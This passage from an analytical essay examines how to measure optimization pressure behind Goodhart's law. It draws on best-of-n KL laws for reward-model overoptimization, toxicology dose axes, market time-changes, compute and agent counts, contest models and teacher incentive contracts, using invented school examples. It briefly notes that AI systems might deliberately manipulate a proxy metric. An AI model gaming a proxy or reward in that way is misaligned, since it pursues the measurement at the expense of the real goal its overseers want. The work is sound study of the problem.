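| KL distance | 49% | about 66 | Steepening |
| d | 70% | about 66 | Steepening |

When plotted against the number of draws, the target rises almost vertically and then declines slowly. After about 3,500 draws the decline becomes gentler with each further draw, so a reader would expect the damage to fade out. When plotted against $d$, the same numbers form a symmetrical arch, and past the peak each equal increase in $d$ lowers the target by more than the one before.

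The two plots also give different impressions of how far away real trouble is. Under this law the target falls back to zero at $d = 5$, which is about 40% beyond the right edge of the plot by $d$. On the plot by draws, that point is at about 200 billion draws, nearly 200,000 times the width of the plot. How close it is in practice depends on how fast anyone can increase the number of draws, which depends on computers and budgets and isn't shown in any of the four plots.

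Statements such as "the peak comes early" or "quality collapses at the end" mean nothing without an axis, unlike "the target peaks at 1.25".

### Plotting the target against the proxy

An analyst can also drop the pressure axis and plot the target directly against the proxy. Each point is then one moment in the optimization, with the proxy score across and the target up. The slope is

$$\frac{dR}{dP} = \frac{dR/dx}{dP/dx}$$

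where $P$ is the proxy score and $x$ is any pressure axis. A relabelling multiplies the top and the bottom by the same factor, which cancels.

Gao and colleagues found that proxy scores under best-of-n grew almost in proportion to $d$, so suppose that $P = 1.25\,d$ in the worked example. At 100 draws, the target grows by 0.239 per unit of $d$ and the proxy by 1.25, a ratio of 0.19. Measured per draw, the rates are 0.00062 and 0.0033, and the ratio is again 0.19. At a million draws, the ratio is −0.35. An official could use this ratio to estimate how much real improvement comes with another point on the proxy, which is about a fifth of a point at 100 draws and a loss of about a third of a point at a million.

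Eliminating $d$ gives the whole curve:

$$R = 0.8\,P - 0.128\,P^2$$

The two terms match two of the mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues suggest that the difference between the proxy's slope in $d$ (here 1.25) and the coefficient $a$ (here 1) measures regressional failure, the kind that comes from noise. Because of this difference, the curve on this plot starts with a slope of 0.8 instead of 1. They expect the downturn, which comes from the $b$ term, to be mostly extremal failure, as the model's answers move away from the kind the proxy was trained on.

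Each point on the plot requires an audit reading, so a government that has audited its schools twice has two points, no matter how many years of state scores it has.

The plot also doesn't show speed, since a state that took twenty years to reach the peak and one that took eighteen months leave the same track. An official can see from it that the next ten points of proxy will bring some loss, but not when those points will arrive.

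The slope still depends on the proxy's scale. If the exam board starts reporting percentiles instead of marks, the curve changes shape, although the target's peak stays at the same height. An easier exam moves every school to the right on the proxy axis. The exchange rate is also useless when the proxy stays constant while the target falls, as in the traffic and epidemic checks by Pan and colleagues.

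### False thresholds in toxicology

Toxicologists have argued for decades over the similar problem of whether a substance has a threshold, meaning a dose below which it does no harm. This matters because a regulator who trusts a threshold can set a safe limit just under it. Many toxicologists plot harm against the logarithm of the dose.

A straight line bends upward when its horizontal axis is made logarithmic, and *Nonlinearity and thresholds in dose–response relationships for carcinogenicity due to sampling variation* (2005) warns that people can mistake the bend for a threshold. In the paper's example, tumours appear in 5% of animals at dose zero and 25% at dose 4, with a straight line between. On a logarithmic axis running from 0.001 to 4, the doses from 0.001 to 0.1 take up more than half the width, but the tumour rate rises by only half a percentage point across them. Over the last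 sixth of the axis, from 1 to 4, it rises by 15 points. The plot seems to show a safe range followed by a sudden rise, although each unit of dose adds the same 5 points to the tumour rate.

This mistake has occurred with real data. Researchers placed six kinds of ultrafine carbon particles in the lungs of mice and concluded that inflammation appeared only when the particles' total surface area passed about 20 square centimetres. Wittmaack (2006), in *In Search of the Most Relevant Parameter for Quantifying Lung Inflammatory Response*, replotted the data. On the logarithmic axis, the points followed a straight line only above about 80 square centimetres, where the response was already levelling off. Extending such a line down to the baseline produces an apparent threshold whether or not a real one exists. When he plotted the low doses on a linear axis, he found no sign of a threshold.

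A real threshold would appear on both linear and logarithmic dose axes, because an exactly flat stretch stays flat when the axis is rescaled. A logarithmic axis can make a gentle slope look flat, but its defenders point out that a linear axis squeezes the low doses, which are the ones people encounter, into a narrow strip at the left. Plotting the low doses separately, as Wittmaack did, addresses both problems.

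On a plot against the logarithm of computing power, a gap that has grown in proportion to computing power from the start will look as if it has only just appeared.

### Markets on a different clock

Financial economists have tried to remove abruptness by changing the axis. Price changes over a fixed interval, such as a day, include far more very small and very large moves than a bell curve would. Kurtosis, a statistic that is 3 for a bell curve and higher when extremes are common, measures the excess. *A Subordinated Stochastic Process Model with Finite Variance for Speculative Prices* (Clark, 1971) reports that the kurtosis of daily price changes in cotton futures is about 19 in one sample and 20 in another.

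Clark argued that days are the wrong unit for measuring price changes. On days with little news, traders do little and the price barely moves. On days with important news, they trade more, and the price makes many small moves in the same number of hours. Mixing quiet and busy days therefore produces more tiny changes and more huge ones than a normal distribution would, even if none of the small moves is itself extreme. Clark proposed measuring time by trading volume instead.

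To test this, Clark sorted each sample of 1,000 days into 20 groups of 50 with similar volume. The kurtosis was close to 5 or below in 38 of the 40 groups, so most of the extremes came from mixing fast and slow days. If volume measured the market's speed, the variance of price changes would rise in proportion to volume. He found that it rose roughly with the square of volume, so volume could separate fast days from slow ones but didn't measure how fast they were.

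Ané and Geman (2000), in *Order flow, transaction clock and normality of asset returns*, counted trades instead of volume and reported "virtually perfect normality in returns" (proportional changes in price).

Some clock of this kind always exists in theory. Geman, Madan and Yor (2000), in *Asset prices are Brownian Motion*, argue that prices move entirely by jumps, but show that a change of clock can always make them continuous and bell-shaped. Murphy and Izzeldin (2005), in *Order Flow, Transaction Clock, and Normality of Asset Returns*, note that this holds for any prices that leave no riskless profit, and that the clock itself may jump. So we learn nothing about markets from the existence of a smoothing clock, just as we learn nothing about schools from a count of cheating teachers inferred from the gap. Ané and Geman's claim was stronger and testable, because anyone can count trades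 without looking at prices.

The idea that stock returns follow a bell curve once adjusted for trading activity has not held up well. Murphy and Izzeldin examined five-minute returns for the technology company Dell and the telephone company WorldCom over 68 trading days in 2000. Adjusting for the number of trades or the volume brought the returns closer to a bell curve, but a standard test still rejected the bell curve decisively.

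In *There's more to volatility than volume*, Lillo, Gillemot and Farmer (2006) measured price changes over a fixed number of trades instead of a fixed time, using about 49 million trades in New York and London. For the drug company AstraZeneca, they used blocks of 24 trades, which lasted about 15 minutes on average, though some took 14 seconds and others 159 minutes. Large price changes were nearly as common over these blocks as over fixed periods of time. Measuring by trades seemed to bring the distribution of price changes somewhat closer to a bell curve in New York in the 1990s, when prices moved in steps of an eighth of a dollar, but never very close. The researchers also tried to reproduce Ané and Geman's result on the same two stocks, Cisco and Intel, and could not. They weren't sure why, but they cite another economist who found an error in the original calculation.

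They also ran a test that an analyst of schools could copy. They randomly shuffled the price changes of individual trades while keeping the number of trades in each 15-minute interval. If the number of trades were driving volatility (the size of price moves), the shuffled series would be volatile at the same times as the real market. Its correlation with real volatility was only 6% to 17%, compared with 35% to 49% for a series measured over a fixed number of trades, which removes the trading rate and keeps everything else.

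An earlier study of London stocks by some of the same researchers traced the largest price moves to gaps in the list of waiting orders. A single trade that meets a gap moves the price a long way at once. Measuring time by the number of trades can't smooth out the move, because all of it happens in one trade.

### Pressures that do not rise together

Relabelling assumes that everyone agrees on the order of the points. That holds when one pressure is rising, but a society usually applies several at once. Here are three invented states that use both bonuses and school closures:

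| State | Bonus per teacher | Schools closed each year for low scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastmoor | $500 | 5% | 9 |
| Fenwick | $1,000 | 1% | 4 |
| Glenport | $1,500 | 2% | 6 |

Glenport applies more of both pressures than Fenwick, so it belongs further right on any sensible axis. Eastmoor has the smallest bonus and the most closures, so its position depends on how the axis weights the two. If the axis is bonus size, the gap falls from 9 to 4 and then rises to 6, but if it is the number of closures, the gap rises from 4 to 6 to 9.

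Adding the two pressures together requires an exchange rate, which determines the shape of the curve. If the analyst values one percentage point of closures at less than $125 of bonus, Eastmoor comes first and the curve dips. Between $125 and $333, Eastmoor is in the middle and the curve has a peak. Above $333, the gap rises throughout. Relabelling a single axis never removes a peak if the points stay in the same order, but changing their order can.

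The same problem arose in the lung studies. For one kind of particle, a larger mass also means more particles and more surface area, so any of the three can serve as the dose. The choice matters when comparing different kinds, because a gram of smaller particles contains more of them and has more surface area. Wittmaack looked for a measure of dose that would put all the particles on a single curve. Surface area calculated from particle size failed in the mouse data. Particle number, measured surface area, and number multiplied by average size all worked quite well, and he concluded that the data weren't yet good enough to identify the right one.

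The same test could apply to a pressure axis. If schools facing bonuses and schools facing closure fall on one curve when plotted against some measure, that measure is a good candidate for a common unit. Best-of-n and reinforcement learning did not fall on one curve when plotted against KL distance.

### When the data are too coarse

A continuous curve can pass through any finite set of readings, so data alone never prove a jump. If a state audits its schools every two years and the gap goes from 4 to 20 between two audits, teachers may have started cheating in one week or drilled students a little more each month. Similarly, the sharp drops that Pan and colleagues saw as their models grew could be breaks or very steep slopes between the sizes they trained.

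Measuring the gap at more closely spaced bonus levels helps distinguish a steep slope from a jump. On a steep slope, halving the distance between two bonus levels roughly halves the difference in the gap. Across a jump, the difference stays the same size however close the two levels are. This test works until the difference expected on a slope is smaller than the audit's error.

*Nonlinearity and thresholds* simulated 20 experiments in which the true tumour rate rose in a straight line from 5% to 25%, with 50 animals at each of five doses. Only 8 of the 20 looked like a straight line. Three showed a threshold, two appeared to show a low dose protecting the animals, and four showed no harm at all. At the lowest dose, the true tumour rate is 7.5%, against 5% in the untreated group. With 50 animals in each group, the dosed group will have no more tumours than the untreated one about 38% of the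 time by chance alone.

Statistical methods that search for thresholds also make mistakes. *Comparing statistical analyses to estimate thresholds in ecotoxicology* tested a method that fits separate straight lines on either side of a possible corner, and the method often found corners that weren't there. The opposite error is also possible. *The hazards of hazard identification in environmental epidemiology* explains that a fitted curve can look smooth even when a threshold lies within its margin of error.

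The ecotoxicology comparison recommends taking more readings around a suspected threshold and being careful with threshold models unless there is a biological reason to expect a threshold. Schools have similar reasons to expect thresholds. A bonus that pays out only above a fixed score gives teachers just below that score a reason to act that others lack. A tutoring company may enter a state only when the bonuses are large enough to cover its costs.

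No set of readings can rule out a jump beyond the last reading. Gao and colleagues caution that their smooth laws may break down, possibly with abrupt changes, once AI systems can deliberately manipulate a proxy.

A statewide average can hide jumps whether it is plotted by dollars or by year. For example, some teachers may alter answer sheets for $300 and others only for $3,000, so the average rises gradually even though each teacher changes abruptly. *Nonlinearity and thresholds* similarly suggests that human cancer data rarely show the bends seen in rodent data because people vary more in susceptibility than laboratory animals do. The state needs audit results for each school to find out whether individual schools jumped.

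## Optimizer compute and the number of optimizing agents

Auditing every school is expensive, and many metrics have no audit at all. An analyst could instead measure what goes into raising the number. Two inputs that look easy to measure are the computing power that programs use to search for higher scores and the number of people or programs searching.

### From computing power to nats

Optimizer compute is the number of arithmetic operations a program uses to search for outputs that score highly on the proxy. A developer can read it from machine logs, whereas measuring KL distance requires a copy of the system from before optimization.

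For best-of-n, compute converts easily to KL distance. If every answer costs the same to write, compute is proportional to $n$, and the KL formula implies that doubling $n$ adds

$$\log 2 - \frac{1}{2n}$$

nats. Going from one draw to two adds only 0.19 nats, and going from 10 to 20 adds 0.64. Later doublings add about 0.69 each.

The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that training compute for the leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If a developer's best-of-n budget grew that fast, KL would increase by at most $\log 5$, or about 1.6 nats, each year. In the worked example where the target peaked at 1,400 draws, the developer would take four and a half years to go from one draw to the peak, and another four to reach a million draws. Because KL grows nearly steadily when compute grows exponentially, the target plotted by date would rise, peak and then fall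 at an increasing rate, as it does when plotted against the logarithm of $n$.

Reinforcement learning converts compute into KL distance at a different rate. Without a KL penalty, KL grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so five times as many steps produces about 25 times the KL distance. Developers can also spend compute on things other than searching harder.

| What a developer buys with five times the compute | Change in KL distance |
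|---|---|
| Five times as many draws in best-of-n | At most 1.6 nats more |
| Five times as many reinforcement learning steps, no KL penalty | About 25 times as much |
| The same extra steps under a strong penalty, once KL has levelled off | Almost none |
| A language model five times as large, same number of draws | None |
| Answers to five times as many questions, same draws for each | None |

Gao and colleagues compared two language models that differed in size by this factor and found nearly the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They also found that larger reward models led to better gold scores, so a developer who uses the extra compute for a larger proxy can improve the target.

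The last row of the table probably matters most outside the laboratory. When a company's computing bill rises fivefold because it has five times as many customers, the optimization pressure on each answer stays the same.

### Counting the world's chips

For a whole economy, the closest public measure of optimizer compute is the stock of AI chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* measures it in H100-equivalents, which compare each chip's peak rate of simple 8-bit operations with that of Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. One of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. The figures are estimates, because chip companies don't consistently disclose sales, and most of the 90% intervals span a factor of about two. That uncertainty is small under best-of-n, where doubling the compute adds at most 0.69 nats.

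Chip sales overstate working capacity because installation takes time. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100-equivalents. Perhaps 12 to 16 million of these were running.

The growth rate of AI chip capacity depends on how capacity is measured. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, peak 8-bit operations across all chips grew 2.6-fold in a year, while capacity for agentic inference (running AI programs that work through a task over many steps) grew 4.6-fold. The larger figure comes from an index of how many agent requests a chip can serve at once, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index assumes that each request carries about 262,000 tokens (pieces of text) of stored context and adds about 1,000 new ones, so memory and the links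 between chips matter as well as arithmetic. By this index, Nvidia's GB300 has eight times the capacity of its older H200, but when Epoch AI checked the index against a real model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput.

If all the new capacity went into extra draws, the two growth rates would add at most 0.96 and 1.53 nats. The choice of index alone can make a difference of up to about 0.57 nats in one year.

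### The same chips with better software

Chip counts don't measure improvements in software. Developers keep finding ways to train a model of a given ability with less compute, and researchers multiply raw compute by this efficiency gain to get effective compute.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* collects estimates of the yearly gain from algorithmic progress, with error bars that run from about 1.1-fold to 300-fold. It gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval of twofold to fiftyfold. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates a gain of about threefold a year for running models rather than training them, based on price declines among open models after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates sixtyfold, based on the models that reach each level of ability with the least compute so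 far.

Suppose a tutoring company uses a program to pick the practice questions that raise state test scores most. The program used 1,000 chip-hours in 2024 and 2,000 in 2026, and the gap between the state score and the audit score widened by 4 points over those two years.

| Assumed efficiency gain per year | Growth in effective compute, 2024 to 2026 | Points of gap per doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2-fold | 4.0 |
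| 2-fold | 8-fold | 1.3 |
| 3-fold | 18-fold | 1.0 |
| 10-fold | 200-fold | 0.5 |
| 50-fold | 5,000-fold | 0.3 |

The chip logs and test scores are the same in every row, but the curve is about twelve times as steep in the first row as in the last. An official would therefore conclude that the metric is fragile if they ignored efficiency, but robust to optimization pressure if they used the fiftyfold estimate.

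The size of the gain the official assumes matters less for one common forecast. If the company freezes its chip-hours at 2,000 and the gap keeps growing by the same amount per doubling, the raw count implies no further widening. The corrected counts imply that the gap will widen by 1.3 to 1.8 points next year for any assumed gain between twofold and fiftyfold. With a larger gain, each doubling widens the gap less but there are more doublings in a year, so the two effects nearly cancel.

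Correcting for efficiency can also reverse the order of two points on the axis, because the correction depends on the date as well as on the compute. If the company had cut its use to 500 chip-hours in 2026, the raw count would have fallen by half. Effective compute would have risen to 4,500 with a threefold annual efficiency gain, but fallen to 605 with a 1.1-fold annual gain.

A single correction factor may not suit everyone. Epoch AI describes experiments in which the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs with thirty times as much compute. A frontier laboratory may therefore have gained much more from the same invention than a tutoring company has.

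Most of these estimates concern training. A company that rents someone else's model cares more about the price of running it, which Epoch AI finds has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year at a fixed level of performance. At those rates, a constant budget buys at most 2.2 to 6.8 more nats of optimization from best-of-n sampling each year.

### How much compute serves one metric

An analyst studying one metric needs to know what share of the world's compute is used to optimize it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Even with the laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total was probably under half. The rest went to smaller developers and to uses such as image and video generation, biology, robotics and recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements people see.

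Meta is the best-documented case for recommendation. It owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and outside estimates from the middle of that year split its compute about evenly between recommenders and frontier AI. Applying that split to the year-end total gives very roughly a million H100-equivalents for recommenders, but their share had probably fallen by then because Meta shifted heavily towards frontier AI in late 2025. The estimate also combines programs that optimize different metrics, such as expected engagement with posts and expected clicks on advertisements.

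Google says about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. The other half is split between its AI laboratory (Google DeepMind) and internal uses such as recommendation, and Epoch AI has to guess the proportions. Its list of other uses doesn't include pricing software.

Not knowing the share matters little if it stays constant, because compute for the metric then grows at the same rate as the total. But a changing share distorts the measurement. If a company doubles its chips while the recommenders' share drops from 50% to 25%, recommendation uses as much compute as before, yet a plot against the company's total compute would show twice the pressure.

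Another approach is to start from the jobs and work out how many chips they need. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* did this for China and arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, close to the 2.7 million that a colleague of the author estimated separately from chip supply. The agreement is limited evidence for the total, because the method multiplies a minimum fleet of 558,000 by five, on the assumption that 20% of chips are working at any moment. The author considers a range of 10% to 30%, which would put the total anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. The author leaves open how much compute recommendation algorithms need.

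Company disclosures would settle much of this, but Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that developers rarely reveal even which chips they have. Researchers often have to infer compute from electrical capacity and spending.

### Spending as a substitute

Teachers drilling pupils and salespeople chasing quotas don't use any compute. Money is one unit that covers both people and machines, and it is easier to find in company accounts than compute. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023.

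The amount of compute a dollar buys depends heavily on the chip. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* reports that Google's TPU v6e delivered almost six times the peak performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 and H200 in late 2025. Part of the difference arises because the TPU price is what Google pays its suppliers, while the Nvidia price is what customers pay. Prices also change for reasons unrelated to any metric. The hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% between the start of 2026 and May, so a company doing the same work would have appeared to be optimizing harder if judged by its spending.

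Spending is worse at measuring effort that somebody has already paid for. Canal Street, the invented school that drilled its pupils for an hour a week, had the largest gap of the three schools but spent only the price of a booklet on the state score. Its teachers were already on salary, and the hour came out of ordinary lessons.

### Searchers who share what they find

The effect of adding a person or program that pursues a metric depends on what the agents do with their results, although counting agents seems to avoid these accounting problems.

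Suppose $N$ schools each try one new lesson format, and then every school adopts the format with the highest test score. This is best-of-n with schools in place of draws. Assume that the formats' scores follow a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The chance that one format scores above a high value $t$ is very roughly $e^{-t^2/2}$, so the expected number of formats above $t$ is about $N e^{-t^2/2}$. This falls to one at

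$$t = \sqrt{2\log N}$$

which is roughly where the best score will be. The approximation runs somewhat high for small $N$:

| Searchers, N | Expected best score | $\sqrt{2\log N}$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 |

Going from 10 searchers to 100 raises the best score by almost one standard deviation, but going from 1,000 to 10,000 raises it by 0.61 standard deviations. A gap that grew in proportion to the best score would look almost flat when plotted against the number of searchers, even if each further tenfold increase still widened it noticeably.

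The calculation assumes that the searchers work independently, but people in the same profession read the same books, and copies of one AI model are even more alike. If the scores have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best score is multiplied by $\sqrt{1-0.9}$, or about 0.32, and a thousand searchers do about as well as four independent ones.

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, similarly argues that two research teams that produce the same blueprint add no more than one team would. Trammell notes that AI copies currently have highly correlated biases, and suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. Some work also has to happen in order. A robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers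 it hires, because someone has to identify, install and test each improvement before starting the next.

He expects these limits to loosen. New copies of an AI model can start with the same knowledge and share their results without years of training, which could produce a large one-time jump in how many can usefully work together. Developers may also learn to make the copies more varied, which would let the same number of agents apply more pressure.

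### Searchers who keep their own results

Suppose that 1,000 schools each try ten formats and keep the best of their own ten. Each school gains 1.54 standard deviations on the proxy, and its choice has moved 1.40 nats. Neither figure depends on the number of schools, so a plot of the average gap against the number of schools would be flat. The total harm could still grow in proportion to the number of schools, because each additional school is under the same pressure.

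If the schools then pool their results and all adopt the best of the 10,000 formats, each gains 3.85 standard deviations, assuming a format works equally well everywhere. The distance rises from 1.40 nats to 8.21. The agent count and the compute stay the same, because no schools were added and no more formats were tried.

### Rivals for one prize

Agents may also compete with each other. Economists often use a model known as a Tullock contest, after the economist Gordon Tullock. There are $N$ identical rivals for a prize worth $V$, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, measured in dollars. If rival $i$ spends $x_i$ and the others spend $Y$ between them, its expected profit is

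$$V\,\frac{x_i}{x_i+Y} - x_i$$

The rival raises its effort until one more dollar brings in exactly one dollar of expected prize:

$$\frac{V\,Y}{(x_i+Y)^2} = 1$$

Identical rivals spend the same amount $x$ in equilibrium, so $Y = (N-1)x$ and the total is $Nx$. Substituting these gives

$$x = \frac{V(N-1)}{N^2} \qquad\qquad Nx = \frac{V(N-1)}{N}$$

If the highest-scoring school wins $100,000, two competing schools spend $25,000 each, or $50,000 in total. Ten schools spend $9,000 each, or $90,000 in total, so total spending is 80% higher and spending per school is 64% lower. A hundred schools spend $990 each, or $99,000 in total, which is nearly the whole prize.

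The result for each school reverses if the state makes the prize grow with the number of schools. At $10,000 of prize money per school, two schools compete for $20,000 and spend $5,000 each, while ten compete for $100,000 and spend $9,000 each. An analyst who knows the number of schools but not how the prize depends on it can't tell whether adding another school raises or lowers the pressure on each.

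Total spending also depends on how each rival's spending affects its odds of winning. If the prize always goes to the rival that spends most, the standard result is that identical rivals together spend the full value of the prize on average, whether there are two or ten.

The three arrangements give quite different curves for the same agent count:

| N | Best score when all share | Score of each when each keeps the best of its own ten | Total effort for a $100,000 prize | Effort per rival |
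|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 1.54 | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.54 | $90,000 | $9,000 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.54 | $99,000 | $990 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.54 | $99,900 | $100 |

The contest model also treats a dollar spent drilling students for the test and a dollar spent on good teaching as the same effort. It can predict how much effort rivals put into raising the proxy, but not the gap between the proxy and the goal, because that depends on how they split the money between drilling and teaching.

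### Counting AI agents

The number of AI agents is harder to define than the number of schools in a state, because one engineer can run a hundred copies of an agent for an afternoon, and one agent can hand parts of its task to others. Published figures tend to cover spending or capacity instead. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that the coding-agent use of OpenAI's researchers, valued at the prices outside customers pay, had recently been doubling about every month. A doubling could come from twice as many agents, agents that run for twice as long, or a switch to a more expensive model.

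The capacity index is closer to a count of agents, since it estimates how many agent requests the world's chips could serve at once. It doesn't show how many agents are running or what they are doing. Epoch AI observed in May 2026 that demand for the leading language models had grown explosively that year, particularly for coding and agentic tasks. Code can be used to optimize any metric, or none, so a count of coding agents is weak evidence of the pressure on a particular one.

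### How the two axes do on the four tests

Compute and agent count both do well on independence, because researchers can read a chip log or count tutors without using audit scores. The efficiency correction weakens this advantage, because researchers usually judge a model's ability by its benchmark scores, and developers can train models to do well on benchmarks without making them much more useful. An Epoch AI author says this could overstate the efficiency gains but thinks the effect is modest. Effective compute may therefore include some proxy inflation.

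Raw compute can fail to show whether optimization pressure rose or fell over several years because software improves, and agent count fails to show this whenever agents start sharing their results. Compute is much more reliable over a few months within one company. If a developer doubles the number of draws and changes nothing else, pressure has risen.

The main weakness of national figures is that their growth is hard to attribute to any one incentive. The world's chip stock would have grown at about the same rate even if the invented state had never paid its teachers a bonus. A plot of the school gap against that stock would probably show a smooth upward curve, because both have risen over time. Records from the tutoring company's program would be far more informative, if the company agreed to release them.

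Compute can be compared across companies that all use best-of-n and need similar compute per answer, because doubling total compute adds about the same KL distance for each of them. Agent count treats a teacher who tries one format a year and a program that tries 10,000 as one agent each.

Experiments could help put agents on a common scale. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents a fixed time to work on the same well-defined problem, such as making a small language model cheaper to train, and finding the point where extra agents mostly duplicate each other's work. If researchers scored the results with both a proxy and an audit measure, they could plot the gap between the two scores against the number of agents and see where it stops growing.

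## Incentive strength

The contest model leaves out how a teacher divides effort between drilling and real teaching. A standard economic model of pay includes that choice and measures pressure by incentive strength. This is how much an actor gains from one more unit of the proxy. A bonus of $100 for each point on the average score gives a teacher an incentive strength of $100 per point.

### Two ways to earn a bonus

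Suppose a teacher can put extra effort into good lessons or into drilling pupils on past questions. A unit of effort on lessons raises learning by 1 point and the state score by 0.6. A unit of drilling raises the state score by 0.8 and has no effect on learning. The two efforts are $a = (a_1, a_2)$, their effects on learning, the target, are $f = (1, 0)$, and their effects on the state score, the proxy, are $g = (0.6, 0.8)$.

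Effort costs the teacher $|a|^2/2$, where $|a|^2 = a_1^2 + a_2^2$, so each extra unit is harder than the last. If the state pays $s$ per point of score, the teacher chooses the effort that maximizes

$$s\,(g\cdot a) - \frac{|a|^2}{2}$$

and the answer is $a = s\,g$. The state score rises by $s|g|^2$, which is just $s$ here because $|g| = 1$. Learning rises by $s\,(f\cdot g)$, or $0.6s$. The gap is therefore $0.4s$, a straight line.

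To find out whether the bonus is worthwhile, subtract the teacher's effort from the learning it produces. (The bonus money itself only moves from one pocket to another.) The net value is

$$s\,(f\cdot g) - \frac{s^2|g|^2}{2} = 0.6\,s - 0.5\,s^2$$

It peaks at $s = 0.6$, returns to zero at $s = 1.2$ and is negative above that.

Learning, the target, never falls as the bonus grows, although the curve resembles overoptimization. At $s = 1.2$, pupils have learned 0.72 points more than they would have without a bonus, and the cost of the teacher's extra effort exactly equals this gain. The curve declines only because the cost of effort grows with the square of the bonus, while learning grows in proportion to it. An audit test would show pupils still improving.

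### What makes learning fall

Learning itself can fall only if drilling takes something away from teaching. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models this by making the cost of effort depend on the total attention a worker gives to all tasks, so raising the reward for one task draws attention away from the others. Its main example is the dispute over paying teachers by test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would stop encouraging curiosity, creative thinking and good writing to teach the tested basics. The paper shows that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when good measures of output exist and workers respond strongly to pay.

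In an extreme case, a teacher works a certain number of hours even without a bonus and finds every activity equally tiring. The smallest bonus for drilling then moves all those hours into drilling, so the gap jumps as soon as the bonus rises above zero.

A limit on the teacher's time produces a milder effect. If the teacher in the first example has room for only 1.4 units of extra effort, the limit makes no difference up to $s = 1$. Above that, each additional unit of drilling displaces a unit of lessons, and the teacher's best choice is $0.7 - 0.1s$ units of lessons and $0.7 + 0.1s$ units of drilling.

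| Bonus per point (s) | Extra drilling | Rise in state score | Rise in learning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 1.02 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| 7 | 1.40 | 1.12 | 0 | 1.12 |

Learning now rises and then falls back to where it began, while the state score keeps rising slowly. If drilling also displaced lessons that the teacher used to give unpaid, learning would end up below its starting level.

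The curve bends where the teacher runs out of time. A teacher with half as much spare time reaches that point at $s = 0.5$, so two schools under the same bonus can be on opposite sides of the peak.

### From dollars to nats

Neither Holmstrom and Milgrom nor Gao and colleagues connect pay to KL distance, but one assumption is enough to do it. Suppose the teacher's effort on each activity varies from week to week along a bell curve with variance 1, and the bonus moves the centre of the curves by $s\,g$ without changing their spread. The KL distance between two such distributions is half the squared distance between their centres, so

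$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{s^2|g|^2}{2} \qquad\qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}} = \frac{s\,|g|}{\sqrt2}$$

Incentive strength is then proportional to $d$, the axis on which Gao and colleagues found their two laws.

Optimization with a KL penalty gives some support for this assumption. If a program starts from the same bell curves and maximizes $s$ times its proxy score minus its KL distance from the start, its behaviour shifts by exactly $s\,g$. The KL distance corresponds to the teacher's cost of effort. When developers subtract a KL penalty from the proxy score, incentive strength is one divided by the penalty per nat.

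In terms of $d$, the net value of the bonus is $d\,(0.85 - d)$, which has the same form as the best-of-n law, $d\,(a - b\,d)$. In the laboratory the gold score itself declined, whereas here learning is still rising and only the balance of learning against effort declines. An analyst who had data only on net benefits might therefore fit the law well and wrongly conclude that pupils were learning less.

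When the teacher runs out of time, $s$ and $d$ are no longer closely linked. In the table, the bonus grows sevenfold between $s = 1$ and $s = 7$, but $d$ rises only from 0.71 to 0.99. Learning falls gradually when plotted against the bonus but very steeply against $d$.

Dollars per point are also hard to compare between actors. If effort costs half as much, the same bonus changes behaviour twice as much, so a tutoring company whose computing gets cheaper will respond more strongly to an unchanged bonus. The figure also depends on how the exam is scored. If the exam board multiplies all marks by ten, the same bonus scheme goes from $100 a point to $10 a point, even though nobody's pay changes.

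### Strong incentives go with good proxies

Officials choose the bonus, and sensible officials pay less for a proxy they distrust, so plotting bonuses against gaps from many places would not by itself show how bonuses affect gaps. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that incentives for one activity become less desirable as competing activities become harder to measure. Their model could explain why a freelance writer may earn a fee per word while a staff reporter on the same publication gets a fixed wage.

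*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. In the example above, distortion appears in $f\cdot g$, which would be 1 for a perfect proxy and 0 for a useless one. Risk is the part of the score that depends on luck. If luck has variance $\sigma^2$ and the teacher's dislike of risk is $r$, Holmstrom and Milgrom's model adds a cost of $r s^2\sigma^2/2$, and the best bonus falls from $f\cdot g$ to $f\cdot g/(1 + r\sigma^2)$.

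Here are three invented states that ignore luck and set the best bonus for their own tests:

| Quality of the test (f·g) | Bonus chosen | Rise in state score | Rise in learning | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
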